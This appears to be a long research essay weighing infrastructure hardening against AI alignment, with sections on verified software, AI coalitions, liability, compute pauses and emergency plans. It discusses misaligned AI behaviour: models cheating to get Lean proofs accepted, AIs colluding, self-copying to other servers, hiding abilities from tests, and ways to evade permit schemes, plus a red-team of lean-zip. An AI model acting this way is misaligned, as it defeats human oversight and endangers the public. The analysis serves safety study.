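Specialists disagree about how well people would detect a deliberate deception. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two of them bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of an apparently important result will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max bets that one will, because AI companies train models by rewarding them for getting proofs accepted, and such training keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas also expects more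 bugs and more cheating, but he bets against it because Lean's users can inspect a proof in so many ways that a trick that gets past one inspection tends to show up in another. He admits that he thought less about misstated theorems, where the proof is valid but the theorem does not mean what people think.

Such misunderstandings happen without any deception. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a verified compression program. More than 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. But the agent found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a more serious flaw in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24 bytes of memory. If a file gave n as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest number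 the machine could hold, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program would then try to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes.

The main theorem about lean-zip was true all along, but it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. An attacker would write a malicious file by hand, which the theorem doesn't cover. Someone who hears that the program is "verified" could easily assume it can safely open any file. A superintelligence that wanted to mislead people could choose theorems that are easy to misread in this way.

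Ruthenis's objection is therefore much more serious for complicated specifications than for simple ones. The rule that a controller must never write outside its buffer fits on one line, and engineers can write it themselves before asking an AI for the proof. If the AI also writes the specification and explains it to them, they depend on its honesty again. Ammann lists a version of this problem among the open questions for ARIA's programme. The programme assumes that people can use AI for formal methods without trusting it blindly, but she accepts that how much it helps them "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". So her team is watching how well alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it is safe to assume the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

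### Defence by other AIs

Where proofs are unavailable, people might rely on AIs they trust to oppose the ones they don't. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, which might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state because other countries are much stronger. Barak thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be in a similar position if aligned ones greatly outmatched it. The aligned ones would usually discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

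Barak measures power roughly by computing capacity, which people and AIs can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Suppose misaligned systems control 1 per cent of the world's computing and use all of it to attack, while a tenth of the rest goes to defence. The defenders then have about ten times as much as the attackers. But if a popular model that runs on 20 per cent of the world's computing turns out to be misaligned, the same split gives the attackers 20 per cent and the defenders only 8. A majority of aligned AIs is therefore no protection if nearly all of them are doing ordinary business, so Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing to go to safety at all times.

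One commenter argued, much as Wei Dai did, that superintelligence would bring many lethal inventions within about five years and that aligned AIs would probably fail to stop at least one of them. Barak took this to assume that defence can require infinitely more resources than attack. The commenter denied this, saying that the resources needed can be finite and still be more than people have. For example, people in 1825 could not have deflected an asteroid heading for the Earth, although deflecting one is possible in principle. Barak does not promise safety, and he says that the aligned systems must dominate completely, as the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia.

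His argument also depends on misaligned systems being a minority, but AIs are much more alike than people are. Another commenter observed that the most powerful AI can copy itself until it runs on most of the available computers. Demski's point about similar training data also applies here, and he added that data from one model has already made others behave like it. A third commenter noted that AIs from different companies differ in some of their values. They could still share a blind spot, such as a type of software flaw that none of them detects, without communicating or having the same goals.

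To collude, misaligned AIs would have to communicate and make a bargain. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences could do this, and Davidson asked why they would prefer one another to humans. Any one of them could betray the rest for a reward from humans. People could back their offer with courts and contracts, whereas an AI planning to break the law and deceive humans gives its partners little reason to believe its promises. Davidson compared this to revolutions, after which the winners often turn on each other.

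Finnveden supports offering such deals but does not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubts that people would credibly offer an AI a large share of the world's future resources. He adds that the AIs might find a way for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not need to trust one another's promises. Above a certain level of AI ability, he thinks, people could probably no longer judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson replies that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company, and that an AI with modest wants might accept much less than a large share, so a few people could pay it. But he concedes that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while humans might well not.

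The chance that one AI will betray the others makes a conspiracy riskier for its members, so it is useful even if it isn't reliable. It doesn't help with shared blind spots, because an AI cannot report a flaw it does not see.

### Dalrymple's change of view

The plan Dalrymple worked on from 2022 to 2025 did not depend on aligned AI. He compared a dangerous AI to uranium, which is unsafe by itself but useful inside a well-built containment vessel. The AI would work in containment, and people would take out only software and small, single-purpose neural networks that came with proofs. Everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would have to use this method or an equivalent, under an international agreement.

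He told The Cognitive Revolution that he now considers such an agreement unrealistic and the plan too late. In 2022 he expected the research to take five to ten years, but it would have to be ready already to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. His main political reason is a late-2025 Reuters report on China's effort to build its own version of the advanced chipmaking machines it cannot buy from the Dutch company ASML. If China's leaders believe the effort may succeed, they have less reason to agree to a slowdown. He still thinks containment is technically possible, and that a box built with enough care could hold a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years.

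Dalrymple now expects both rogue AIs and many aligned ones. He wants the aligned ones to form a coalition against the rogue ones, and he sees the tools from his old programme as a way for its members to prove things to each other, so that one AI could use another's software after checking the proof. The coalition would mostly earn money by writing business software. It would also spend some of its time on public goods such as fully verified operating systems for phones and computers, so aligned AIs would in effect do the hardening.

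His optimism comes largely from talking to the models. He has questioned each new one for signs of wisdom since GPT-2, and in 2025 he began to get answers that impressed him. He also cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to write insecure code also made it praise Hitler. He infers that good behaviour must spread from one area to another in the same way. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, but says the estimate rests more on his own impressions than on the published evidence. Other people can't check those impressions, and a model that had learned to sound wise would presumably impress him just as much.

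The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, worried that an AI doing months of work might have a small chance of betraying its user. Dalrymple replied that if 20 AIs work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never vote to defect. This is right if the AIs fail independently. But if one fault can make all 20 defect together, with the same daily probability, there is about a 31 per cent chance that this happens within a year.

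Dalrymple thinks giving the AIs different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves, would probably create enough diversity, but his own example suggests otherwise. He suspects, though he says he cannot prove it, that Claude plays ruthlessly in business simulations because its training taught it that tests are games. Such a habit is part of the model's weights, so 20 copies of Claude with different instructions might all have it. He also recommends mixing models from different companies, under a council of 5 to 31 members. That range comes from a calculation he made several years ago and never wrote up.

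He also believes that good AIs should find it easier to cooperate than rogue AIs, because they are all good in the same way, while rogue AIs differ from one another. But Demski's argument about similar training data suggests that rogue AIs might be alike too, and Finnveden's argument suggests that they could cooperate even if they weren't. Proofs can't show which AIs belong in the coalition either. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the AI that wrote it will stay loyal, and a misaligned AI could supply valid proofs until it had more to gain by leaving.

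Dalrymple acknowledges that he has no good account of how the coalition would start, beyond many people trying things until something works. He expects the coalition to need at least several months, and probably a year or two, before it could defend anyone. His old plan was meant to be safe regardless of the AI's goals, but the new one fails if most capable AIs are misaligned.

### Authority that nobody had to steal

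Barriers such as verified controllers and encrypted links keep out attackers who lack permission. Suppose the grid operator gives an AI valid credentials for every substation because it balances supply and demand faster and more cheaply than the control room staff. If the AI is misaligned, it can send the command OPEN over a link protected by a one-time pad, and the controller will correctly execute it.

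The operator can limit how the AI uses its authority. A verified controller could block any command that would disconnect more than a small share of customers within an hour, unless two engineers approved it. This would prevent a sudden blackout, but it would also delay larger changes when there was a good reason for them. As the AI built up a record of good decisions, the operator would be tempted to raise the limit.

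Kokotajlo thinks the United States in the *AI 2027* scenario could, in principle, build up its industry and armed forces in a way that would remain safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He expects it not to, because the precautions would slow it down in the race with China, officials would already have decided that the AIs were aligned, and the AIs would be superhumanly good at politics. Hardening could then even help misaligned AIs. If one legitimately runs a data centre with its own well-protected power supply, that protection also makes it harder for people to switch the data centre off.

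People might also lose control without any AI planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they cannot function without people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this dependence disappears.

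Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals and may go out of business. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Voters could demand protection, but the companies that gain from AI would have more money to influence politics and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay fairly rich but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

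Security measures and formal proofs do little to stop this process, because every step is legal and the people with authority hand it over themselves. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions does not stop it either, since an AI that raises its company's profits as intended can still contribute to the general loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process. This threat therefore lies partly outside the choice between hardening and alignment.

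The argument is a chain of plausible incentives, not a dated forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might cause enough unrest to interrupt that progress, and governments have often taxed and redistributed wealth when voters insisted. Dalrymple, by contrast, considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable over the next hundred years. He does not think this is necessarily bad, because people can flourish without being in charge. His view is reassuring only if the AIs in charge are as wise as he hopes.

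Ammann, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has brought the concern into her programme at ARIA. One of its open challenges is whether institutions can adopt AI tools without losing the means by which people keep those institutions serving human interests. The same pressures affect hardening directly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and workers will stop investing in human skills once they expect machines to take over the work. A grid operator that expects AI to run its substations has little reason to keep training crews to work the breakers by hand, and would have higher costs than its competitors if it did.

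## What hardening needs from governments, infrastructure owners and AI companies

A grid operator that keeps crews to work the breakers by hand pays their wages, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose hardening its substations would cost $10 million a year and prevent damage averaging $40 million a year. Only $4 million of that damage would be the operator's own, in repairs and unsold electricity. The other $36 million would fall on factories that stop, shops whose food spoils and patients whose equipment fails. The operator would therefore lose $6 million a year by paying for hardening that prevents four times its cost in damage.

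Misaligned AI widens this gap. An AI that hijacks a company's computers may use them only to attack someone else, so the owner has little reason to care. Protection against a catastrophe also benefits everyone, including people who didn't help pay for it. AI companies have a similar problem, because a company that delays a model loses customers to its rivals and gets only a small share of the safety benefit. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They think better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them.

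### Liability for hijacked equipment

In the 2025 sequel to his techno-optimism essay, Buterin considers who should be liable when an AI causes harm. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. But a user may be poor or anonymous, so he would extend liability to companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making owners liable for any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, an idea he thinks deserves more attention.

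In the example, the grid operator would then owe the other $36 million, and spending $10 million to avoid $40 million would make financial sense. The government would not have to decide whether physical keys, verified controllers or repair crews were the best protection. Buterin likes liability partly because detailed rules go out of date. SB-1047, a California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model nearly as good as the best.

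Liability works less well for rare disasters. Suppose an operator worth $1 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a hijacking that does $100 billion of damage. The average damage is $100 million a year, but the operator cannot lose more than it owns, so its average liability is only $1 million a year. It will not spend $10 million on hardening to avoid that. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer has more to lose and can charge careless operators more. American law already requires the owners of nuclear power stations to buy insurance and to share the cost of a large accident at any station. But no insurer could pay for the loss of a whole society, and the courts that award damages might not survive it.

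For the worst cases, a government would therefore have to penalise owners of insecure equipment before any harm occurs, for instance by fining utilities that fail a test attack. That brings back some of the detailed rules Buterin hoped to avoid. He also warns against imposing liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits discourages small innovators, and he accepts that liability doesn't reach armies. Liability suits large owners such as utilities and cloud companies much better than households, which cannot repair a flaw in a router they bought.

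### Paying for defences that nobody sells

Suing the volunteers who maintain open-source software would mainly make them stop, so securing that software requires outside funding. Buterin has worked on one method, quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that gets $1 from each of 100 people receives $10,000, while one that gets $100 from a single donor receives only that $100. This rewards broad support, but it also favors popular projects over the obscure libraries that other software depends on.

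Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Suppose their answers imply that a grid controller owes 30 per cent of its value to an encryption library, which owes 40 per cent of its own value to a mathematics library. Of $1 million awarded for the controller, $300,000 would go to the encryption library, which would pass $120,000 of that to the mathematics library. AI models fill in the comparisons that jurors have no time for, and the models whose answers best match the jurors' get the most weight. A misaligned model might steer money away from a defence that would hinder it. The method also rewards past usefulness, which may be a poor guide to where the next attack will come.

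### What governments had done by the end of 2026

Early access to new models can also help defenders. Anthropic offered it voluntarily in Project Glasswing, and on 2 June 2026 a White House executive order made a version of it American policy. The order's subjects include AI cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and the prosecution of cybercrime (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). National security agencies may get early access to the models best at hacking, but the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

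Thirty days is short compared with the time repairs take. The defenders in the earlier example, who fixed 600 of their 12,000 flaws a month, would repair only 5 per cent in that time. Security agencies are also an awkward choice of first user, because some of them break into foreign computers and so have a reason to keep flaws secret. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a hacking tool leaked from the NSA, disrupted British hospitals. A policy designed for hardening would give utilities, hospitals and software maintainers early access and money for staff to make the repairs. In late August, *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) was still discussing how the order could reshape funding and security standards for essential services.

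On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it too is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its message to the companies as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord may improve the companies' own precautions, but it does not address the grid operator's $6 million shortfall.

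The Singapore Consensus deals more directly with hardening. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of American and Chinese AI companies. In July 2026 they made societal resilience a separate priority, alongside assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They want tools that patch critical infrastructure faster, worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders, and a shared system for reporting AI incidents, similar to how competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. The document is a research agenda and does not commit anyone to funding these measures.

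### A weekly permit for AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

1. Manufacturers put a trusted security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each sign the same message with a secret key.
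3. Every machine checks the three signatures and then runs for another week.
4. If AI begins to do something that risks a catastrophe, any of the three bodies can withhold its signature, and all the machines stop when their current permission runs out.

A machine can check a signature without being able to forge one, so an AI that controls a data centre cannot renew its own permit. It would have to steal three keys, break the cipher, tamper with the security chips or persuade all three bodies to keep signing. But any one body can also shut down the AI industry, by mistake or to extract a concession. If each has a 5 per cent chance per year of refusing without good reason, the chance of a needless shutdown is 14 per cent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut this to 0.7 per cent, but the AI would then need to persuade only two bodies.

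The chips would have to be in place long before the emergency. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, all new hardware has the security chip, and nobody retires the old hardware. The permits would cover half of the total after one year, 90 per cent after a little over three years, and 99 per cent after nearly seven. If superintelligence arrives by 2028, a scheme that began today would not achieve Buterin's cut in time.

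Even with full coverage, a shutdown could take up to a week, which is too slow to stop an attack that lasts hours. A shutdown would be more useful against an AI that needs many copies of itself. A 99 per cent cut would reduce the 300 million copies in the earlier calculation to 3 million. Buterin thinks a cut of this size could decide a fast contest between people and a runaway AI.

Defenders would lose their computers too. The scheme cannot spare a hospital's AI or the models that write security patches, so repairs would slow down just when people had gained time to make them. A grid operator that relied on AI to balance supply and demand would need staff who could take over within days. Some hardening has to come before the pause, or governments will be afraid to use the pause.

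Buterin considers armies the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt them and the companies that work closely with them. The weekly message makes such exemptions difficult because it isn't tied to any one machine, so nobody can renew an army's permit without renewing everyone's. But a government could order chips without the lock from a factory on its own territory. Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch this, and armies tend to resist inspections. The inspectors would have a smaller job, though, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin writes that military exemptions "must not be allowed", because progress by armies alone might increase the danger.

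He regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today. The time gained is for building defences, and he believes a year of work in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true of a society that mobilises, but the slow response to known software flaws in 2026 suggests that a pause alone would not make it do so.

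### Emergency plans

Suppose a technician at a grid company notices that the AI balancing supply is copying itself to another company's servers. She needs to know whether this is an emergency, whom to call, and who can order the other company to disconnect. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no agreed answers to these questions. It found that governments have no common way to analyse a loss of control, and that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

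Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition with criteria for detection, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and containment measures that staff can apply quickly. They also ask governments to consider making incident reports compulsory. These measures are cheap compared with rebuilding a grid. But they caution that containment may fail if the AI has already gained control of significant resources, and that firewalls and malware detectors may not be enough. They add that early warning relies heavily on developers' own tests, where a model may behave differently than it does in use.

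The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could prevent either government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, provided that both have agreed beforehand what to report.

### How widely to spread powerful AI

These measures do not settle how many organisations should have powerful AI. Buterin notes that many people oppose models with published weights because they think defence is hopeless and the only good outcome is for a well-meaning company to reach superintelligence first. He expects defence to fail mainly when one developer gets far ahead, so he thinks blanket opposition to open models would help create the failure its supporters fear. He does not conclude that people should speed up the most advanced AI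 as long as they publish it. He also supports publicly run AI, which would give governments and infrastructure owners their own tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight to what terrorists and small hostile states could do with the same models. They want governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect model weights from theft, much as governments restrict the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. The Singapore Consensus supports part of their worry, reporting that open models are involved in many cases of misuse, that their safeguards are fairly easy to remove and that nobody can recall a model once it is public. It estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

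That gap is the defenders' adaptation buffer. In the example of the 12,000 flaws, shortening it from 12 months to 3 would leave attackers with 10,200 usable flaws instead of 4,800. A ban on open models might lengthen the gap, but it would take capable models away from small utilities and poorer countries that cannot pay for closed ones. A better compromise might be to publish each model after a delay and let defenders use it online in the meantime. The delay could be short for models that mainly help with software and much longer for those that help design biological viruses, because air filters take years to install.

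Buterin and his opponents are partly worried about different attackers. Open models could counterbalance a misaligned system at a leading company, but they also arm small groups that no counterweight would deter. Some of Buterin's critics have moved towards him on the first point. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, whose authors include Kokotajlo, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

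### Surveillance and sabotage as alternatives

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is a reason to doubt that spreading power can ever be safe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, such as an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. If the urn contains a black ball, people will eventually draw it unless they stop inventing things. Civilisation would then probably survive only with extremely effective policing and a much stronger form of global government. The "freedom tag" that Buterin criticises is Bostrom's illustration of what such policing might involve, though Bostrom does not call for anyone to introduce it now.

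The policing would have to be nearly perfect. If one person in ten million wanted to use the household bomb, there would be about 820 of them worldwide, and a system that caught 99 per cent would miss about eight. Hardening would do little better against a weapon that destroys whole cities. Buterin's warning that a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system is a good reason not to rely on surveillance against misaligned AI. But such weapons may still be possible, and for some of them hardening may offer no good alternative to surveillance.

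Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy for a world without a dominant power. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks to disrupt model training, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, states would tell each other in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and allow rivals some view of what happens inside.

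MAIM partly conflicts with hardening, because deterrence by sabotage requires data centres to remain easy to sabotage. A country that verified its software and protected its power supply against a misaligned AI would also protect its own AI projects from sabotage by rivals. It could try to harden everything except the data centres, but these often share a power grid with everyone else, and a misaligned AI could exploit any weakness left for foreign saboteurs. The threat of sabotage also works only before an AI escapes, because destroying the original data centre achieves little once copies are running in many countries.

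A rival also has to recognise a bid for dominance in time, which is difficult. Satellite images can show a new data centre but not a better training method. An unsure government might strike too late or attack a harmless project.

RAND's Rideout strategy also borrows from the Cold War, but it is more hopeful for hardening than MAIM because it allows both sides to protect themselves. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state with human-level AI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If a country can survive being second, its government has less reason to cut corners or attack first. However, a measure meant to counter weapons may look like preparation for an attack.

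### Delays that AI companies choose

Hendrycks and colleagues say that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the military competition, but Anthropic has tried a modest one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other projects.

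Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. This would slow the process by which each model helps to build the next. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the time gained. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

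| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The waits postpone dangerous abilities by more than their own length because each late model also delays its successors. They don't postpone them by years, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures come from one group's model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

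An extra 126 days would help hardening a little. At the rate they managed in the autumn, open-source maintainers would patch about 480 more flaws, roughly a tenth of the Anthropic-reported flaws still open in November. The 10,000 crews in the earlier example would fit filters in about 15 per cent of America's commercial buildings. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

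Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry and notes that the company asking for a slowdown was in the lead. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but each company still gains if the others slow down more than it does. Amodei's proposals address some of these concerns because he asks for laws that would bind Anthropic too, including laws that would let the government block dangerous models.

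Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. American companies could therefore give up about a year at most without losing their lead, and ARIA no longer expects an agreement in time to give them longer.

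## Hardening as a substitute, a backup or a way to buy time

A year's delay is too short to harden a whole country and may be too short to solve alignment. How much to rely on hardening or alignment depends on whether people expect hardening to replace alignment, back it up or buy time for it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the demands on hardening differ between these three roles.

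### One calculation for three claims

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment fails and a misaligned system attempts a catastrophe, and a 30 per cent chance that hardening fails to stop it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3), so hardening as a backup cuts the risk from 20 to 6 per cent.

Hardening helps much less if misaligned AIs built the defences. It might then fail in 90 per cent of the cases where alignment has failed, and the probability of both failing would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The defences would remove only a tenth of the risk, even though they might cost just as much and look just as solid.

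Hardening also protects against people who misuse an obedient AI or an open model. The next table adds a 10 per cent chance of such an attack when alignment succeeds, or 8 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.1). Hardening fails in only 30 per cent of these cases, because the AIs that built the defences were honest.

| Cause of the catastrophe | No hardening | Independent hardening | Hardening by AIs that may be misaligned |
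|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 20% | 6% | 18% |
| People misuse aligned or open AI | 8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Total | 28% | 8.4% | 20.4% |

So it can be worth letting AIs build defences even when their loyalty is in doubt. About three quarters of the benefit in the last column comes from cases where the AIs are loyal and the danger comes from people.

Hardening that replaces alignment has to withstand far more attacks than hardening that backs it up. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. A theory of victory allows roughly a one in a thousand chance of failure each year. If alignment works so well that a serious attempt comes once a decade, the defences can let one attempt in 100 through and still meet that standard. If 100 attempts come every year, the defences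 can let through only about one in 100,000, so hardening without alignment would have to be a thousand times more reliable.

Real attacks are not fully independent. A hundred attackers who all look for the same flaw will all fail if it isn't there, and defenders learn from the attacks they survive. But later attackers may be more capable than earlier ones, so a defence that has held 99 times could still fail against the next.

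The main difficulty with buying time is that defences fail more often as AI improves. Suppose the chance that a misaligned system attempts a catastrophe is 20 per cent each year, and researchers need five more years to solve alignment. Without hardening, the chance of getting through those years without a catastrophe is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 per cent. Defences that fail 30 per cent of the time raise it to 73 per cent. But if AI keeps improving, so that the failure rate climbs steadily from 30 per cent in the first year to 90 per cent in the fifth, the chance is only 52 per cent. In this example, holding AI's abilities steady helps about as much as building the defences, since each adds about 20 percentage points.

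### Keeping AI within a safety range

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* compares a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, with its safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, either by widening the range or by holding the frontier back. In both cases, developers need to know where the frontier and the limit of the range are.

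Carlsmith counts hardening as one way to widen the range of AI capability that developers can handle safely, alongside better control of an AI's motives. If a developer can trust its AIs' motives up to level 50 on some scale of capability, but the world's defences would defeat even a misaligned AI of level 60, the range extends to 60. How much time this adds depends on how fast developers are moving. At ten levels a year, they would take a year to get from 50 to 60, but at 40 levels a year they would take three months.

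Hardening raises the level of AI capability that defences can withstand. This helps every developer at once, including careless ones, whereas a company's private alignment methods help only that company. But that level is hard to determine, because defenders can test a power grid against today's AIs but not next year's, and a misaligned AI might hide its ability to break in. A sensible developer would therefore stop well short of the level at which it expects the defences to fail.

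Carlsmith distinguishes two acceptable outcomes, both of which avoid losing control of AI. In "victory", people also get the main benefits of superintelligence, while in "costly non-failure" they give up some of those benefits. Hardening has a realistic chance of replacing alignment only in the second case, where people stop at a level of AI that their defences can handle and stay there. Keeping control would then depend heavily on restraint as well as hardening.

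The evidence in the earlier sections suggests rough limits for each claim, though people could reasonably draw them elsewhere.

| Claim | Most capable AI for which it is plausible | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening replaces alignment | No better than human experts at the skills an attack needs | Few enough copies for people to watch |
| Hardening buys years for alignment | About the level of top human experts | Developers hold AI near that level |
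| Hardening backs up alignment | Somewhat better than top experts | People or trustworthy AIs build and check the defences |

Societies hold off human experts with bad intentions, so the first claim is reasonable for AIs of similar ability. But an AI that finds thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks has already passed that level in computer security. None of the three claims is dependable against a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else. Hardening might reduce the damage from some attacks, but nobody could count on it to prevent a takeover.

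### Nielsen's case against putting alignment first

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people worried about AI have put too much effort into alignment. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence (ASI) will give to whoever or whatever uses it. If that power includes a cheap way to kill most of humanity, it matters little whether a human or a rogue AI is in charge.

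Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s to make AI safer. It also made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and that success helped set off the race to superintelligence. Nielsen expects this to happen repeatedly, because each advance in alignment makes it possible to sell a more powerful system.

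The safeguards also do not last. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model and made it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want models without the restrictions of a consumer product. Alignment work may therefore speed up the development of dangerous abilities without making the world any harder to attack.

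It is hard to say how much this effect matters. ChatGPT might have succeeded a little later without Christiano's method, and companies had strong commercial reasons to find some way of making chatbots behave. Steven Byrnes also objected that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, its alignment is what matters most. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies will pay for plenty of it anyway. He thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant AI less likely overall, but sooner if it does happen.

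He wants hardening to complement alignment, not replace it. He says safety is a property of a system in a particular environment. Nobody can make a match safe just by redesigning it, because fire safety also depends on the buildings around it. Similarly, he argues, a safe superintelligence needs both an aligned AI and a changed world. He would put the next researcher or dollar into work that companies will not fund, such as governance and public defences.

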